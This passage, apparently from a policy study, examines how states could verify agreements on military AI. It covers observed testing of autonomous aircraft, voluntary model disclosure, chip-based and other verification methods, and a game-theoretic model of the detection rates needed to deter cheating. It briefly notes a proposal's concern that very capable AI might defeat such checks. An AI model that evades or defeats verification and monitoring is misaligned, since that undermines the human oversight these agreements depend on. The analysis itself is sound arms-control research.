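| Conduct in encounters | Distance, speed and course | Very little |
| Exercises | Place, time and the larger craft | Tactics, some of which rivals can watch anyway |
| Markings | Whether a craft carries the agreed mark | Very little |
| Testing procedures | Published documents, and any tests that observers attend | Weaknesses that the tests found |
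| Computing facilities | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Other military and commercial work on the same machines |
| The software itself | Nothing until the craft acts | How to deceive or disable every craft that runs it |

The proposed incidents agreement for autonomous craft deals mainly with the first row. Vienna Document inspections belong in the second row because they let foreign officers check whether an exercise matches its notice.

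Tests with observers are a possible compromise, because the visitors would see what an aircraft does without reading its code. The host might fly it past a dummy ship twenty times while the visitors choose the angle, the speed and the moment at which the radio link fails. Twenty clean runs would be reassuring but not very precise evidence, because an aircraft that misbehaved in one encounter out of seven would still pass them all about 5% of the time. The host could also install especially cautious software for the tests. The visitors would learn more by comparing the tests with how the same type of aircraft behaves on ordinary patrols.

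AI companies have some practice in disclosing tests voluntarily. OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). Participants recommended that developers publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and the safeguards against them. They also recommended sharing incident reports, data and evaluation methods, and having several organisations test a model together by trying to make it misbehave.

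Shoker and colleagues see an opportunity because safety research and performance research are largely separate. A company can publish a test for dangerous answers without helping competitors build a stronger model, and several had done so by 2023. The same approach works for some military software. For example, two defence ministries could share a set of questions that reveals whether a decision-support system gives contradictory advice. The approach works less well for weapons, because safety advice can also make them more effective.

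Voluntary disclosure is also weak because the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. A ministry may also adapt a commercial model with its own data and instructions, so that the public system card no longer describes the system in use. A neighbouring state would need some way to confirm that the tests were run on the deployed system.

### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Technical proposals from 2025 concentrate on large-scale AI, and an older comparison by Coe and Vaynman helps explain why. Checking a ban on producing bomb material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. Checking a ban on turning existing material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where a small team might do the work quickly and disguise it as ordinary explosives testing. Training a large AI model is more like producing bomb material, since it needs many specialised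 chips and a lot of electricity. Installing a small model on a drone is more like turning that material into a weapon, and may need only a laptop and a cable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with verifying three main things: where AI chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that a model's test results are authentic. It recommends tracking the chips rather than the data centres because an owner can move chips to another building.

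*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use. Some work inside the chip, some observe it from outside, and some depend on people. If a state defeats one layer, another may still detect the violation. The table shows how the main methods could work.

| Method | What it could detect | Main difficulty | Could it reach a small model on a drone? |
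|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips that certify what they run | Work that differs from what the owner declared | The owner has the chip and may break or bypass the feature | Only if the drone's chip has it |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | The heavy data exchange typical of large training runs | Each side may suspect the device of spying | No |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | False declarations about what the chips computed | Inspectors need protected access to secret code and data | Only if the owner hands over the model |
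| Sensors for physical signs such as power use | Chips that are busy when the owner says they are idle | Other computing also uses power | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects of any size | Informants face danger, and some may be wrong or dishonest | Yes, if somebody talks |

Of these methods, repeating a sample of the work is the closest to material accounting. An operator might declare that it used its chips for weather forecasts in March. Inspectors would choose a few hours at random, rerun the calculations and compare the results. If the chips had instead been training a model to recognise missile launchers, the operator would have to invent calculations that matched the declared output. But the check works only on declared chips, so somebody also has to look for undeclared ones, as the IAEA has to look for undeclared uranium.

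Much of this technology needs more development before a government could rely on it against a determined rival. Both proposals discuss unsolved problems, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whether very capable AI might defeat the checks. In 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still found a lack of sufficiently reliable solutions, and called on AI researchers to take a leading role in developing them. Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. ABACC and the IAEA have had decades to agree on jointly used cameras, and a camera in a fuel store could be used to steal much less information than a device inside a military data centre.

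Even if all of this worked, it would miss much of what could start a fight over a reef. The patrol aircraft in the collision could have run on a small model trained on a modest number of ordinary chips, or adapted from one that anyone can download. Large-scale verification would be more useful for decision-support systems that run on large language models. If two neighbours promised to test such a system in every language their officers use, a method for authenticating the results could show that they came from the stated model, but not which model the officers consulted during a crisis.

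### How likely does detection have to be?

No inspection catches everything, so negotiators need some idea of how much detection is enough. A simple repeated game with invented numbers gives a rough answer. Two neighbours have agreed not to send autonomous aircraft near a disputed reef. In every period, say a year, each decides whether to keep the promise. The letters stand for what a state gets in one period:

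- T = 5 for a breach that the other side does not detect
- R = 3 when both show restraint
- P = 1 when both compete openly

Two more quantities matter. The first is δ, the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points today. The second is q, the chance that the other side detects a breach in the period it happens. Detection ends the agreement for good, and open competition follows.

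A state that cheats gains T − R, or 2 points, at once. If its neighbour detects the breach, the state will get 1 point instead of 3 in every later period. That costs it 2 points a year for ever, starting next year. With the discount, the loss is 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), which adds up to 18. Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection times 18 is at least 2, so q must be at least 2/18, or about 0.11. The general formula is:

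q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

An 11% chance of detection is a low requirement. Suppose the agreement also bans something more valuable, such as software that can find a rival's hidden missile launchers, and T rises to 15. The immediate gain is then 12 points while the possible loss is still 18, so q must be at least 12/18, or 0.67. This is a problem for limits on software, because the most tempting breaches are also among the hardest to detect. Breaking rules about encounters, by contrast, gains a state little and is likely to be detected.

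The result also depends on how much a government cares about the future. If it expects a war or its own fall from power, δ might be only 0.5. Then even the modest breach worth 5 points would be tempting unless detection was certain.

So far the neighbours never accuse each other wrongly. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption in their model, where monitoring can miss a breach but cannot raise a false alarm. With military AI, false alarms are likely. An aircraft might drift towards the reef because of a software fault, or a neighbour might misread a radar track. Let f be the chance that a wrong accusation ends the agreement in any period when both sides have kept it. Restraint then pays if:

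(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ (T − P) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

The left side is what a state gains, compared with open competition, by keeping its promise until a false alarm ends the agreement. The right side is what it gains by cheating until the neighbour detects it. Without false alarms, an honest state gains 2/0.1, or 20 points. With f = 0.05, it gains only 2/0.145, or about 13.8, because the agreement will probably not last. Detection then has to be better to deter cheating. The table gives the lowest q at which a state gains at least as much from restraint as from cheating.

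| Chance of a wrong accusation per period | Breach worth 5 | Breach worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.21 | No value is high enough |

In the bottom right corner, restraint is not worthwhile even if the neighbour detects every breach. An honest state expects to lose the agreement soon anyway, so it does better to breach first and gain the 15 points. A procedure that lets the accused state explain itself, and reduces wrongful endings of the agreement from 5% to 1%, would make restraint worthwhile again at a detection rate of 74%. Better sensors alone could not do this if the false alarms continued. But the procedure must not accept every excuse, because that would lower q as well.

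The game leaves out a good deal. Unlike the agreement in the game, real agreements seldom end permanently after one breach. The American and Soviet navies, for example, argued about violations every year but kept their agreement. A punishment milder than permanently ending the agreement would make lasting cooperation easier to restore but cheating more attractive. The game also lets the two sides return to equal competition after a breach, although successful cheating might give the cheater a permanent advantage. Coe and Vaynman include that possibility, which raises the level of monitoring an agreement needs.

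In the game, inspection is free and harmless, so the security problem does not appear. Suppose visits to the neighbour's drone bases teach a government enough to raise its payoff under open competition from 1 to 2. It then has less to lose if its cheating is discovered, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. If the visits raised that payoff above 3, the government would prefer to end the agreement and use what it had learned.

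The least realistic assumption for AI is that every breach is deliberate. A government may order its aircraft to stay away from the reef and then discover that a software fault sent one there. Punishing that government as a cheat would not deter the next fault, but it would give officials a reason to hide it. The agreement could treat a fault as a lesser breach if the owner reports it promptly and grounds the other aircraft with the same software until it has fixed the problem. The neighbour could check by radar that those aircraft stay grounded.
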